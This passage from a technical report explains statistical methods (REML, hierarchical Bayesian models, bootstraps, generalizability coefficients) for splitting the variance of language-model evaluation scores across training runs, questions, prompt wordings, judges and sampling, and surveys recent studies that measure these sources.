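Suppose the three run averages had been 85, 86 and 84, with the same scatter inside each run. The between-run mean square would be 4, and the estimate of $\sigma_R^2$ would be $(4 - 8)/4 = -1$. A variance cannot be negative. The estimate is negative here because both mean squares are noisy, especially the between-run one, which has only two degrees of freedom. This design would produce a negative estimate about 60% of the time if the recipe had no run variance, and about 20% of the time if the true standard deviation between runs were 2.6 points.

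Most analysts replace a negative estimate with zero. The original estimator is correct on average because its negative values offset the ones that are too high, so truncating it raises the average. When the true run variance is zero, the truncated estimates from this design average 0.8.

The developer does more harm by taking the zero estimates literally. In the invented comparison, setting $\sigma_R$ to zero because three runs happened to give similar results cuts the standard error from 5.1 points to 2.9, which is the standard error for a claim about the weights alone.

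### Restricted maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood finds the recipe mean and variance components that make the observed table of scores most probable. The usual formula for that probability assumes bell-shaped effects. Plain maximum likelihood tends to underestimate variances because it measures scatter around an average fitted to the same data. If the three run averages were exact, it would divide their sum of squared deviations, 18, by 3 instead of 2 and estimate a variance of 6 instead of 9.

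Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) corrects this by using only combinations of scores that don't depend on the mean, such as the difference between two runs, and choosing the variances that make those combinations most probable. For the table above, it gives the same estimates as the mean squares, 8 and 7. For the second set of averages, where the mean squares gave −1, REML gives 0 because it doesn't allow negative variances, and it attributes all the scatter to sampling noise, with a variance of 7.3.

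REML handles unbalanced data and several crossed factors at once, which is awkward to do with mean squares. Messing used it to fit mixed models, which combine fixed and random effects, to results from tests that crossed questions, prompt variants, judges and temperatures. To see how precise the component estimates were, Messing simulated 200 new datasets from a fitted model and re-estimated the components from each, a procedure called a parametric bootstrap.

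*Comparison of some positive variance estimators for the Fay-Herriot small area model*, from Statistics Canada, compares REML with estimators that always return a positive variance. In its simulations, REML had the lowest bias and the highest variance of the estimators tested. The suggested cause of the high variance is that REML is defined in two pieces rather than as a smooth function of the data. An analyst who chooses REML therefore gets an estimate that is about right on average but varies more from one study to the next.

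### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian analysis gives each unknown quantity a prior, a probability distribution that expresses which values are plausible before seeing the data. Combining the prior with the probability of the data under each possible value gives the posterior, which expresses which values are plausible afterwards. A hierarchical model uses distributions at several levels. Each run has its own acceptance rate, these rates vary around a recipe mean with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, and $\sigma_R$ has a prior too.

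The statistical model then uses data from all the runs to estimate each run's true rate, which statisticians call partial pooling. Run 2, for example, averaged 88, while the overall average was 85. With $\sigma_R^2 = 7$ and a sampling variance of $8/4 = 2$ for an average of four passes, the model keeps $7/(7+2)$, or 78%, of the 3-point gap and estimates the run's true rate at about 87.3. If the developer had made only one pass, the sampling variance would have been 8 and the model would have kept less than half of the gap. Noisier scores move further toward the average, so an extreme result from a handful of answers has less influence.

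*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a software package for such models, built at the UK AI Security Institute. The package represents the levels of a typical evaluation, with repeated answers inside questions, questions inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains. It is meant for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, whereas the paper's rule of thumb for an ordinary t-test is at least 20 to 30 points in each group. Luettgau and colleagues also argue that a posterior suits decisions about thresholds, because it can give the probability that a model has crossed one. If a developer sets a threshold of concern at 25% on a dangerous-capability test, scores of 24.9% and 25.1% call for much the same response.

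The weakness lies in the prior, which matters most for the component with the fewest levels. Suppose the developer has only the three run averages, 85, 88 and 82, and treats them as exact. With a flat prior, which treats every positive value of $\sigma_R$ as equally plausible, the posterior's 95% interval for $\sigma_R$ reaches up to 135 points, even though the standard deviation of a percentage can't exceed 50. With a prior shaped like the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the upper limit falls to about 9. Luettgau and colleagues note that choosing a prior adds a degree of freedom to the method, but also makes the analyst's assumptions explicit.

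### Yes-or-no scores

An answer that scores 0 or 1 has a total variance of $\mu(1-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the average rate, so the base rate fixes how much variance the components have to share. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, give the split for a test with $n$ prompts and $k$ answers to each. If the probability of a positive answer varies across prompts with variance $\sigma^2$, the average score has variance

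$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2}{nk} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Milletarì and Kundu describe an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one kind of task and 80% on another, where the first kind makes up three quarters of the tasks. Its average success rate is 35%, so a single result has a variance of $0.35 \times 0.65 = 0.2275$. Differences between the tasks account for 0.0675 of that, or about 30%, and chance within a task accounts for the rest.

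If a model accepts shutdown 99% of the time, the total variance is only about 0.01, so every component, including sensitivity to wording, must be small. Small components on such a test don't mean that the model would be equally steady on harder questions.

A logistic model, which HiBayES uses for yes-or-no data, measures effects in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A wording that adds 0.5 to the log-odds raises a 50% acceptance rate to 62%, a 90% rate to 94% and a 99% rate to 99.4%. These are the same effect in a logistic model, but effects of 12, 4 and 0.4 percentage points in a linear model. The logistic model assigns a fixed variance of $\pi^2/3$, about 3.29, to the randomness of a single answer, whatever the base rate.

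The two scales can give very different variance shares for the same behavior. Suppose the log-odds of a yes vary across questions with a standard deviation of 1. Questions then account for $1/(1 + 3.29)$, or 23%, of the total variance in the logistic model, at any base rate. In a linear model, they account for about 17% if the typical question gets a yes half the time, and about 2% if it gets one 99% of the time. Messing's two models nearly agreed on the multiple-choice test MMLU, as the previous section described. But on a safety test where 94% of answers were safe, the share from judges disagreeing about particular items was 44% in the linear model and 87% in the logistic one.

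Neither figure is the true share. Developers usually report a difference in percentage points, and the formula for its standard error uses the linear components. These components apply only near the base rate of the test that produced them. The logistic components carry over better between tests with different base rates, but the developer must convert them back into percentages before using them to plan a study.

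*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam et al., 2026) compares five estimators on the same 29,923 pass-or-fail results, from 54 models run on nine agent benchmarks through 13 scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions). Linear models assigned most of the variance to the residual, while logistic models assigned more of it to particular tasks and models. Logistic models fitted without priors sometimes collapsed a component to zero. Bayesian logistic models avoided that, but their posteriors for the scaffold component were skewed. On one software-engineering benchmark the median was 0.19 and the mean 0.27, so reporting a single number would have hidden a long upper tail. A fifth method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the effects, attributed 40–57% of the variation to task-by-model interactions, against 1–11% for the Bayesian models. Hardy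 and colleagues attribute part of that gap to the method's lack of a separate residual term, which forces unexplained variation into the interactions. They advise analysts to trust the ranking of the components when the methods agree on it, and otherwise to conclude that the test has too few conditions to answer the question.

### Few training runs

Because training is expensive, a developer will usually have only a few runs from which to estimate $\sigma_R$. If run effects are bell-shaped, the standard interval for a variance, which HELM's *Interval Estimation for the Variance* (2008), a mathematics workbook for engineering students, teaches, follows from the chi-squared distribution. For $J$ runs whose scores have a sample standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

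$$s\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad \text{to} \quad s\sqrt{\frac{J-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values cut off the top and bottom 2.5% of the chi-squared distribution with $J-1$ degrees of freedom.

| Training runs | Lower limit | Upper limit | Interval if $s$ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52$s$ | 6.3$s$ | 1.6 to 18.9 points |
| 5 | 0.60$s$ | 2.9$s$ | 1.8 to 8.6 points |
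| 10 | 0.69$s$ | 1.8$s$ | 2.1 to 5.5 points |

Three training runs are too few to tell whether a recipe produces models that hardly differ or models that differ widely. Once each run's score is precise, adding questions doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the small number of runs. The developer can reduce it a little by pooling runs from two recipes, provided that both have the same run variance. Three runs of each recipe give four degrees of freedom, the same as five runs of one.

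Other factors with few levels have the same problem. In the data of Hardy and colleagues, the estimated standard deviations among models and among scaffolds were almost equal on the log-odds scale, at 0.78 and 0.79. But the 95% interval was 0.52 to 1.07 for the 54 models and 0.06 to 1.74 for the 13 scaffolds. Even with nearly 30,000 results, the standard deviation among scaffolds could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

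These intervals also assume that the data are normally distributed. *1-Sample Standard Deviation Test*, a paper from the statistical software company Minitab, describes the chi-squared method as extremely sensitive to this assumption and potentially very inaccurate when data are skewed or heavy-tailed. Unlike the interval for a mean, the chi-squared interval doesn't become reliable for such data as the sample grows.

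Training runs can easily violate the assumption, because a run sometimes fails outright. *Sparse Binary Reward Degrades Agent Uncertainty Quantification in Multi-Seed Evaluation* describes a text-and-image model trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only for success. The model succeeded on 36% of tasks with one training seed, but its output degenerated with another. The usual 95% interval for the success rate ran from −13% to 65%, even though a success rate can't be negative.

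A failed run is more misleading when the sample doesn't include it. Suppose that four out of five runs of a recipe accept shutdown about 88% of the time, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the fifth accepts only about 70% of the time. The true standard deviation across runs is 7.3 points. A sample of three runs includes no low one about half the time, and the sample standard deviation $s$ is then near 1 point. As a result, the 95% interval for the standard deviation misses the true value about 38% of the time, nearly always by being too low. No estimator can recover a kind of run that the sample doesn't contain, although a heavy-tailed model for the run effects would at least give such runs some probability.

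### Simulations and comparisons of methods

An analyst can test an interval method by simulation, setting the true value and counting how many of the intervals contain it. The share that do is the method's coverage, which should be 95% for a 95% interval.

In the April 2026 version of the study, Messing simulated test scores with variation from items, prompt wording, judges and temperature, and compared five analyses, with 100 simulated datasets for each analysis and number of items. The naive analysis used one prompt and one judge and divided the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of items. Its coverage fell from 42% to 7% as the number of items grew. Using three prompts and including a term for them held coverage at around 55%, and adding three judges raised it to about 85%. The fourth analysis added three temperatures, and the fifth added the interactions.

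How badly naive intervals fail in a real evaluation depends on the size of the omitted prompt and judge components. Messing repeatedly drew subsets from 4,676 matches on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and compared a single judge and prompt with an average over three judges and five prompts. The coverage of naive intervals was reasonable with 100 matches but 78% with 2,000. Intervals that included prompt and judge variance kept coverage at or above 95%. On MMLU, naive coverage was 91–93%. The size of the drop in coverage in the first simulation is therefore due in large part to its settings, which Messing rescaled from a study of ideology ratings for illustration.

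Evaluators who want to avoid a full statistical model often use the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed data with replacement and records how much the score varies. Resampling individual answers ignores the similarity between answers to the same question. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains two alternatives for data in which each person wrote several texts, and both apply equally to questions with several answers. The cluster bootstrap draws people and keeps all the texts of each person drawn. The hierarchical bootstrap also redraws the texts within each person, which makes it more conservative. Both become erratic when samples are small and the rate is close to 0 or 1. They also work poorly on training runs. With three runs, one in nine resamples contains the same run three times, and the bootstrap's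 standard error for the average is about 18% too small.

An ICML 2026 study, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, compared naive intervals, a bootstrap over items, the cluster bootstrap and hierarchical Bayesian models on question-answering benchmarks and one agent benchmark. The first two methods ignored the hierarchy and gave biased estimates, which could make models look significantly different when they weren't. The cluster bootstrap accounted for the hierarchy, but its estimates shifted substantially with the amount of data. On the agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data. This stability helps when data are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a strong prior stabilizes an estimate even when the prior is wrong.

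Prompts can also resemble each other. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, on four sets of attack prompts, with 25 answers per prompt. Its Bayesian model grouped prompts by similarity of meaning, learned the number of groups from the data, and gave every prompt in a group the same probability of success. The Bayesian model predicted results on held-out prompts with 4–73% less error than statistical models without groups. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

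In the study by Llewellyn and colleagues, grouping prompts often narrowed the interval, even though it left fewer independent samples. On one attack set, the naive estimate for Mamba was 31% (interval 22% to 40%), and the grouped estimate was 26% (24% to 28%). Using groups labeled by people instead gave an estimate of 20%, outside both intervals. The grouped model gives each group equal weight, which changes what the score measures, and its interval doesn't account for groups that could have been in the test but weren't. The evidence supports grouping prompts for prediction more strongly than it supports the width of the grouped intervals.

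The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also recommends mixed models, in its 2026 publication AI 800-3. NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which treats the questions as fixed, from generalized accuracy, which treats them as random. The agency compared methods on simulated data and on results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. Dividing the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of questions gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. A well-specified logistic mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions. It can also show differences between tests with the same average score. The models scored about 83% on both a set of table problems and a set of logic problems, but the table problems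 differed more from each other, and the models answered each one more consistently.

The simulated results all depend on the rules that generated the data. If the analyst draws run effects from a normal distribution and then fits a model that assumes one, good coverage shows that the method and its software work under that assumption, but not whether real training produces occasional failed runs. Messing's simulations vary prompts, judges and temperatures, and NIST's decomposition separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question, so neither tests an estimate of run variance. A simulation also can't show how large a component really is, because the analyst chooses its size. In real evaluations the components are genuine but nobody knows the true score, so the comparisons on real data measure stability and prediction instead of coverage. Messing's Chatbot Arena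 test has real judgments and a known target, but the target is the average of the same three judges and five prompts, and other judges might have produced a different average.

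## Experiments that resample and reword the same model

An evaluator can sample a model's answers repeatedly, rephrase the questions and swap the judge without changing the model's weights, for little more than the cost of running the models. Most measurements of variance components in language models come from experiments of this kind. They can't measure run variance, because each model comes from a single training run. Their results on the other components seem to contradict each other. On the same multiple-choice test, changes to the prompt account for more than half of the variance in one study and under 3% in another. Sampling noise is the largest source of error in some studies and negligible in others.

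### Question error and sampling error

Wang compared many pairs of models on tests of correctness and split the error of each comparison into sampling error and question error, which comes from the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, each model answered every problem about 1,000 times, which measured its success rate on each problem almost exactly. For most pairs, the question error was less than half the sampling error from a single answer per problem. Since variances are squares of standard errors, sampling made up more than 80% of the variance of a typical difference with one answer per problem.

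Pairing explains this result. Two models with similar overall scores tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the variation due to problem difficulty. Sampling noise doesn't cancel, because the two models draw their answers independently.

A simplified model from Wang makes this exact. Each question has a success probability $u$ that both models share. The values of $u$ follow a U-shaped beta distribution with an average of $p$, so most questions are either easy or hard. One model's answer then has a variance of $p(1-p)$, half from differences between questions and half from sampling. In the difference between two models' answers to the same question, the question part is zero and the sampling part is

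$$E[2u(1-u)] = p(1-p)$$

If both models succeed half the time, an unpaired comparison has a variance of 0.50 per question, half of it from sampling noise. Pairing removes the other half, leaving 0.25. The same formula predicts the standard error of a paired difference from accuracy alone. If two models each answer 500 questions once and get about 70% right, the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. Real models don't share exactly the same $u$, but the prediction matched the total error well on the tests that Wang examined.

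Question error shrinks further when the two models are closely related. It was about one sixth of the sampling error for two models that continued training from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks. Averaging 36 answers per task would make the two errors about equal and cut the total error to about a quarter of its size with one answer per task.

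Temperature changes how much of the error comes from sampling and how much from the questions. On CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, sampling error was larger than question error at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A low temperature moves a 70% chance of success closer to certainty, so what would have been a lucky difference between the two models on a question becomes a fixed one. Averaging over many answers to each question therefore helps much less at low temperatures.

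The split is also easy to get wrong with few answers per question. When Wang drew five answers per question from the MATH500 data, a naive estimate of the question variance was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions. An average of five answers still contains sampling noise, which looks like a difference between questions. Subtracting the expected noise, as in the mean-square method of the previous section, reduced the error to an acceptable level.

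These measurements all concern correctness, and Wang leaves open whether they carry over to other tests. The proposed explanation for the models' similarity is that developers train them on similar data with similar methods. Developers don't all aim for the same answers about shutdown or borderline requests, so question error could be a larger part of the total on value-relevant measures. Each question also appears in only one wording, so any difference in how two models react to that wording counts as question error.

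### Refusals that change from one answer to the next

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured sampling noise in the refusal of harmful requests. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts at four temperatures, from 0 to 1, with five sampling seeds at each. A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. On 18–28% of the prompts, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same label.

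This figure includes more than sampling noise, because changing the temperature changes the probabilities themselves. When Larsen compared only the five answers at temperature 1.0, the labels differed on 12–24% of prompts, and at temperature 0 they still differed on 5–12%. The judge caused some of these differences. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers on 154 prompts, but the judge labeled them inconsistently on nine of those prompts. Across all 20 settings, the average share of unstable prompts fell from 25% to 18% when partial compliance counted as compliance, and to 11% when it counted as refusal.

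The share of prompts whose label changes between answers rises with the number of answers sampled, so it can make sampling noise look larger than it is in a comparison. If a model refuses a prompt 97% of the time, it has a 46% chance of complying at least once in 20 answers, although the variance of one answer is only 0.03. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, 92.6% of answers agreed with the most common label for their prompt. The average sampling variance of an answer is therefore at most about 0.074, and a refusal rate calculated from one answer to each of the 876 prompts has a sampling error of at most 0.9 points.

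Sampling noise matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a model will refuse one particular request. Larsen calculates that, for the 454 combinations of model and prompt that produced at least one compliant answer, a user would typically need only two tries to get such an answer. The unstable prompts, those for which fewer than 16 of the 20 answers shared a label, were concentrated in a few subjects. They made up 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material and none of the 15 about self-harm.

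Larsen used each prompt in a single wording. Wording can have a much larger effect on refusals. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) asked models to recommend doctors, nursing homes and other local providers. Models never refused a version that asked for a list, but for doctors and nursing homes they refused two versions framed around advice and trust 64–84% of the time. Asking for advice is arguably a different request from asking for a list, so some of this gap is a reasonable response to a change in meaning.

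### Prompts, paraphrases and typos

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of prompts and sampling in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models ten prompts that all asked for uses of a plastic bottle, and collected 100 answers to each prompt from each model. Software counted the ideas and rated their originality from 1 to 5.

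| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model-by-prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Sampling | 11% | 34% |

The 36% does not measure prompt sensitivity as this report defines it, because half of the prompts added instructions intended to change the answers. One told the model that it was the most creative person on the planet, another to think across domains such as art and survival, and a third to avoid generic ideas. These three prompts scored 3.89, 3.88 and 3.81 on average, compared with 3.49 for the plain request. Four other prompts differed from the plain request only in minor ways, such as word order or typos, and scored between 3.48 and 3.63. The variance among the averages for the plain request and these four is about one seventh of the variance among all ten. Even that is too high for pure rewording, because the rephrased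 prompt, which scored highest of the four, also asked for ideas "that go beyond typical uses", unlike the plain request.

The result depended as much on the choice of measure as on the choice of prompts. Haase and colleagues scored an answer's originality as the average over all its ideas, which already smooths out some of the randomness, while a count of ideas has no such averaging. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 216 ideas in response to the plain request, with a standard deviation of 132. None of the prompts asked for a particular number, which may be why they had so little effect on the count.

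For a comparison of two models, the model-by-prompt share matters more than the prompt share. Grok 4.1 scored higher than GPT-5.1 (4.39 to 4.25) with the prompt about being the most creative person, but lower (3.30 to 3.54) with a prompt to think step by step. Both gaps are many times larger than the sampling error of averages over 100 answers, so an evaluator who used only one of these prompts would have confidently reached the opposite conclusion from an evaluator who used only the other. All the prompts concerned a plastic bottle, so the experiment can't show how much the results would vary between questions.

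In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests and two open-ended ones while trying to keep the meaning fixed. They added typos, extra spaces, padding characters or surrounding text, or had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. In 99.8% of the cases they checked, the altered question kept all the crucial information. These alterations accounted for about half of the variance in whether an answer was correct for most of the open models, and for more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each version only once, so these shares also include sampling noise, and Romanou and colleagues therefore treat them as upper bounds.

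The worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by no more than 1.2 points in seven of the eight models, and by 5.7 points in GPT-5. The worst word-level change, such as a typo or altered spacing, lowered it by 6.5 to 9.4 points. Evaluators can avoid most of that loss by writing clean questions. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, however, and they may be more uniform than the phrasings people would write, or easier for a model to read. Rankings were less stable than these averages suggest, since a single type of change altered the order of the six open models in 63% of cases.

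Wording can considerably affect value-relevant measures. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested whether five models that read both images and text would give up a correct answer under pressure from the user, using five pressure conditions with four wordings of each. The standard deviation between pressure conditions was 2.1 times the standard deviation between wordings, on the log-odds scale. Rewording a condition therefore shifted the results almost half as much as switching to a different condition. Some of this shift would cancel if an evaluator compared two models on the same wordings.

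Some apparent sensitivity to wording comes from paraphrases that change the question. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested five versions of each type of objection a user might make to a model's answer. Models were graded as abandoning their answers 0.9% of the time in response to one version and 25–30% of the time in response to three others. Those three left out a request to reconsider, so the models responded to the framing instead. For example, a model told that its friends disagreed would reply that it had no friends. When the abandoned answers were graded again, 50–99% of them, depending on the model, were replies of this kind. A variance analysis of the original labels would have shown a large wording effect, although most of it came from a label that combined two behaviors.

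### Judges and the limit on adding questions

Differences among the judge models accounted for most of the variance of the average score in Messing's analysis of AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. Three judge models each rated 141 answers, which four models had given to 36 prompts, as safe or unsafe under five versions of the judging instructions, with repeats. Differences in the judges' overall strictness contributed 43.8% of the variance, their disagreements about particular answers 16.7%, and their different reactions to the same change in instructions 12.4%. Differences among the answers contributed 20.8%, and the average effect of the instructions' wording contributed under 0.5%.

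The tested models' answers stayed the same, so the figure for wording measures only the effect of rewording the judges' instructions, and the repeats measure only how consistently the judges label. The experiment can't show how much a safety score would change if an evaluator reworded the questions or collected new answers. The judges' combined share of about 73% is fairly robust, as it stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing dropped any one judge. How that share divides is less certain, since an earlier version of the study put disagreement over particular answers at 44%. Going from one judge and one set of instructions to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running the full experiment would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost.

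A judge's strictness cancels out when it applies equally to both models being compared, so the 43.8% overstates the problem for a developer who wants to know which model is safer. A judge's preference for one of the models still affects the comparison. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) scored three models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, using five judges that included the three models themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B scored itself 0.11 points above GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 scored itself 2.57 points above Qwen.

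Anand's study of benchmark size, which the section on the statistical model introduced, shows why more questions can't fix this. For $I$ questions, $K$ judges and $N$ repeated judgments, the error variance of one system's score relative to the others is

$$\text{Var}_{\text{error}} = \frac{1}{I}\left(\sigma_{si}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{sik}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{KN}\right) + \frac{\sigma_{sk}^2}{K}$$

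Here $s$ is the system, $i$ the question and $k$ the judge. Adding questions shrinks every term in the brackets but does not change the system-by-judge term, $\sigma_{sk}^2/K$. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended requests, raising the number of questions from 30 to 805 with a single judge lowers the smallest significant difference from 0.58 to 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 5. If every term shrank with the number of questions, this difference would fall to 0.11.

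The same term limits how reliably a benchmark can rank systems. The generalizability coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, it approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sk}^2}$$

For MT-Bench, Anand estimates this ceiling at 0.60 when the pool of possible judges includes a weak model and an outdated one, and at 0.80 when it contains only six current models. Reaching a coefficient of 0.8 with 30 questions takes 25 judges from the first pool and 5 from the second. Replacing a generic rubric with MT-Bench's template, wider scale and reference answers also cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3.

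These figures come from general tests of answer quality, so the system-by-judge variance for a test of shutdown or refusal could be larger or smaller. Anand also generally had each system answer each question once, so the system-by-question term includes the sampling noise in the answers. The study did repeat the judging, but the service that passed requests to the judges stored their responses and at first returned an identical copy for 99.8% of the repeats. An evaluator who overlooked this would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent.

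### Why the studies rank the sources differently

Much of the disagreement comes from dividing up different variances. Some studies split the variance of a single answer, and others split the variance of the average score. Zhu and colleagues report both for the same data. These are their estimates for Qwen 2.5 7B, where the average score comes from one answer to each of 80 questions and a single judge:

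| Source | Variance of a single score | Share | Variance of the average score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1.530 | 36% | 0.0191 | 2% |
| Sampling | 0.266 | 6% | 0.0033 | 0.3% |
| Judge | 0.947 | 22% | 0.9465 | 96% |
| Residual | 1.486 | 35% | 0.0186 | 2% |

Averaging over 80 questions divides the variance from every source by 80 except the judge's, because the same judge scored all the answers. The judge is only the third-largest source of variance in a single score, but it accounts for nearly all the variance of the average.

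The same distinction helps to explain the two results for MMLU. Romanou and colleagues found that changes to the prompt produced over half of the variance on this test, while Messing attributed only 2.7% to all the prompt terms together. Romanou and colleagues divided the variance of single answers. If a typo makes a model lose one question and gain another, both answers add to that variance, but the average score stays the same. Messing divided the variance of the average score, which ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four clean wordings. The two studies also changed the prompts in different ways, and Romanou and colleagues' figure includes sampling noise. The variance of single answers matters to a user who wonders whether rephrasing a question would change the answer, while a developer comparing average scores needs the variance of the average, together with any wording effect that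 differs between the two models.

Differences between questions account for about 80% of the variance of the average score in Messing's MMLU results, whereas sampling is the largest source of variance in Wang's MATH500 results. One reason is that Messing analyzed scores, while Wang analyzed differences between scores. Most of that 80% is difficulty that all models share, which would cancel in a paired comparison. The question-by-model term, at 10.5%, would not cancel. The other reason is that repeating a question added very little information on MMLU. With the same number of calls, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the calls first for new questions and then for new wordings. A model choosing from a few options on MMLU will often pick the same one every time, whereas on MATH500 it writes out a solution that can go wrong in a different place on each attempt.

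Base rates also affect the ranking, because every variance component is small when nearly all the answers are the same. In the AILuminate data, the variance was concentrated in the few borderline cases on which judges disagreed. An evaluator who used only Larsen's copyright prompts would get the opposite impression of how much sampling matters from one who used only the self-harm prompts. A developer who wants to know how noisy a shutdown test is therefore has to measure the noise on the test's own questions.

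## Value surveys given to models in different wordings

Researchers often measure a model's values with questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. They score the model's answers as if a person had given them and compare the result with the scores of other models or of whole countries. Survey questions have no correct answer, so a model's choice changes more easily with the wording than it would on questions that do.

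### From questionnaire to score

The Integrated Values Survey, which merges two large international surveys, asks people questions such as how justifiable they think abortion is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Ten of its questions are used to build the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, whose axes run from survival to self-expression values and from traditional to secular values. Researchers average each country's answers and apply principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of answers on which countries differ most. They place a model among the countries by applying the same calculation to its answers.

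The Political Compass Test asks whether respondents agree or disagree with 62 statements and uses an unpublished formula to convert the answers into an economic and a social score, each from −10 to +10. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) describes 40 people in a sentence or two each and asks respondents to rate how much each one is like them, from 1 to 6. The ratings give scores for ten values, such as security, benevolence and power. Some people rate everything high, so researchers subtract a respondent's average rating from each score.

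A researcher surveying a model must also decide how to read its answers. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods. The first takes the model's probability for each option's label, such as "A". The second scores the whole option, such as "A. Strongly agree". The third lets the model write freely and extracts its choice from the text. This third method can miss minority answers, because an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five answers at temperature 0.7. All three methods gave noticeably different results when the prompt style, option labels or option order changed, so the instability isn't specific to one method.

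### Twelve models and ten questions

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the ten map questions to 12 models, ranging from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. To measure sampling noise, they asked each question ten times in one wording with different sampling seeds. To measure prompt sensitivity, they asked it in 30 wordings. They then compared both with the spread among the 12 models' average answers to that question, in a noise-to-signal ratio:

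$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{sampling}} + \sigma_{\text{wording}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answer is larger than the typical difference between models. Three of the 120 combinations of model and question had no ratio because the model refused to answer. The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the other 117 (42%) and above 2 for 14. The median was 0.87.

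These four cases show how the ratio behaves on questions with a scale from 1 to 10. The last column replaces the sum of the two standard deviations with the square root of the sum of their squares.

| Model and question | Sampling | Wording | Spread among models | Published ratio | Ratio if variances add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini, homosexuality | 1.40 | 1.51 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| Mistral 7B, importance of God | 2.26 | 3.74 | 1.90 | 3.16 | 2.30 |
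| AceGPT 7B, abortion | 4.12 | 3.97 | 1.46 | 5.56 | 3.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, homosexuality | 0 | 1.23 | 2.16 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The published ratio overstates the combined noise because it adds standard deviations instead of variances. Nguyen and Ahmad acknowledge this and present the sum as a conservative upper bound. Recalculating all 117 ratios from their published components with the square-root formula leaves about 37 (32%) above 1. The sum also counts some noise twice for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Nguyen and Ahmad queried these models at their default temperature in all 30 wordings, so the wording figure already includes sampling noise.

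The ratio also describes a single answer to a single wording, which few careful evaluators would rely on. If an evaluator asked Phi-3 Mini about homosexuality once in each of the 30 wordings and averaged the answers, the noise would shrink by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, and the ratio would fall from 0.95 to about 0.17. Comparing the models on the same wordings would also cancel some of the wording noise, because the models shared part of it. The wordings were neutral, friendly or combative in tone, and on average both the friendly and the combative ones pushed the models toward self-expression and secular values.

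In other respects the ratio understates the noise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows zero sampling noise on every question because its interface offers no sampling seed and Nguyen and Ahmad ran it at deterministic settings. Its median ratio of 0.46 therefore reflects prompt sensitivity alone, and Nguyen and Ahmad call it a lower bound. An evaluator can measure sampling noise without a seed by asking the same question ten times at an ordinary temperature.

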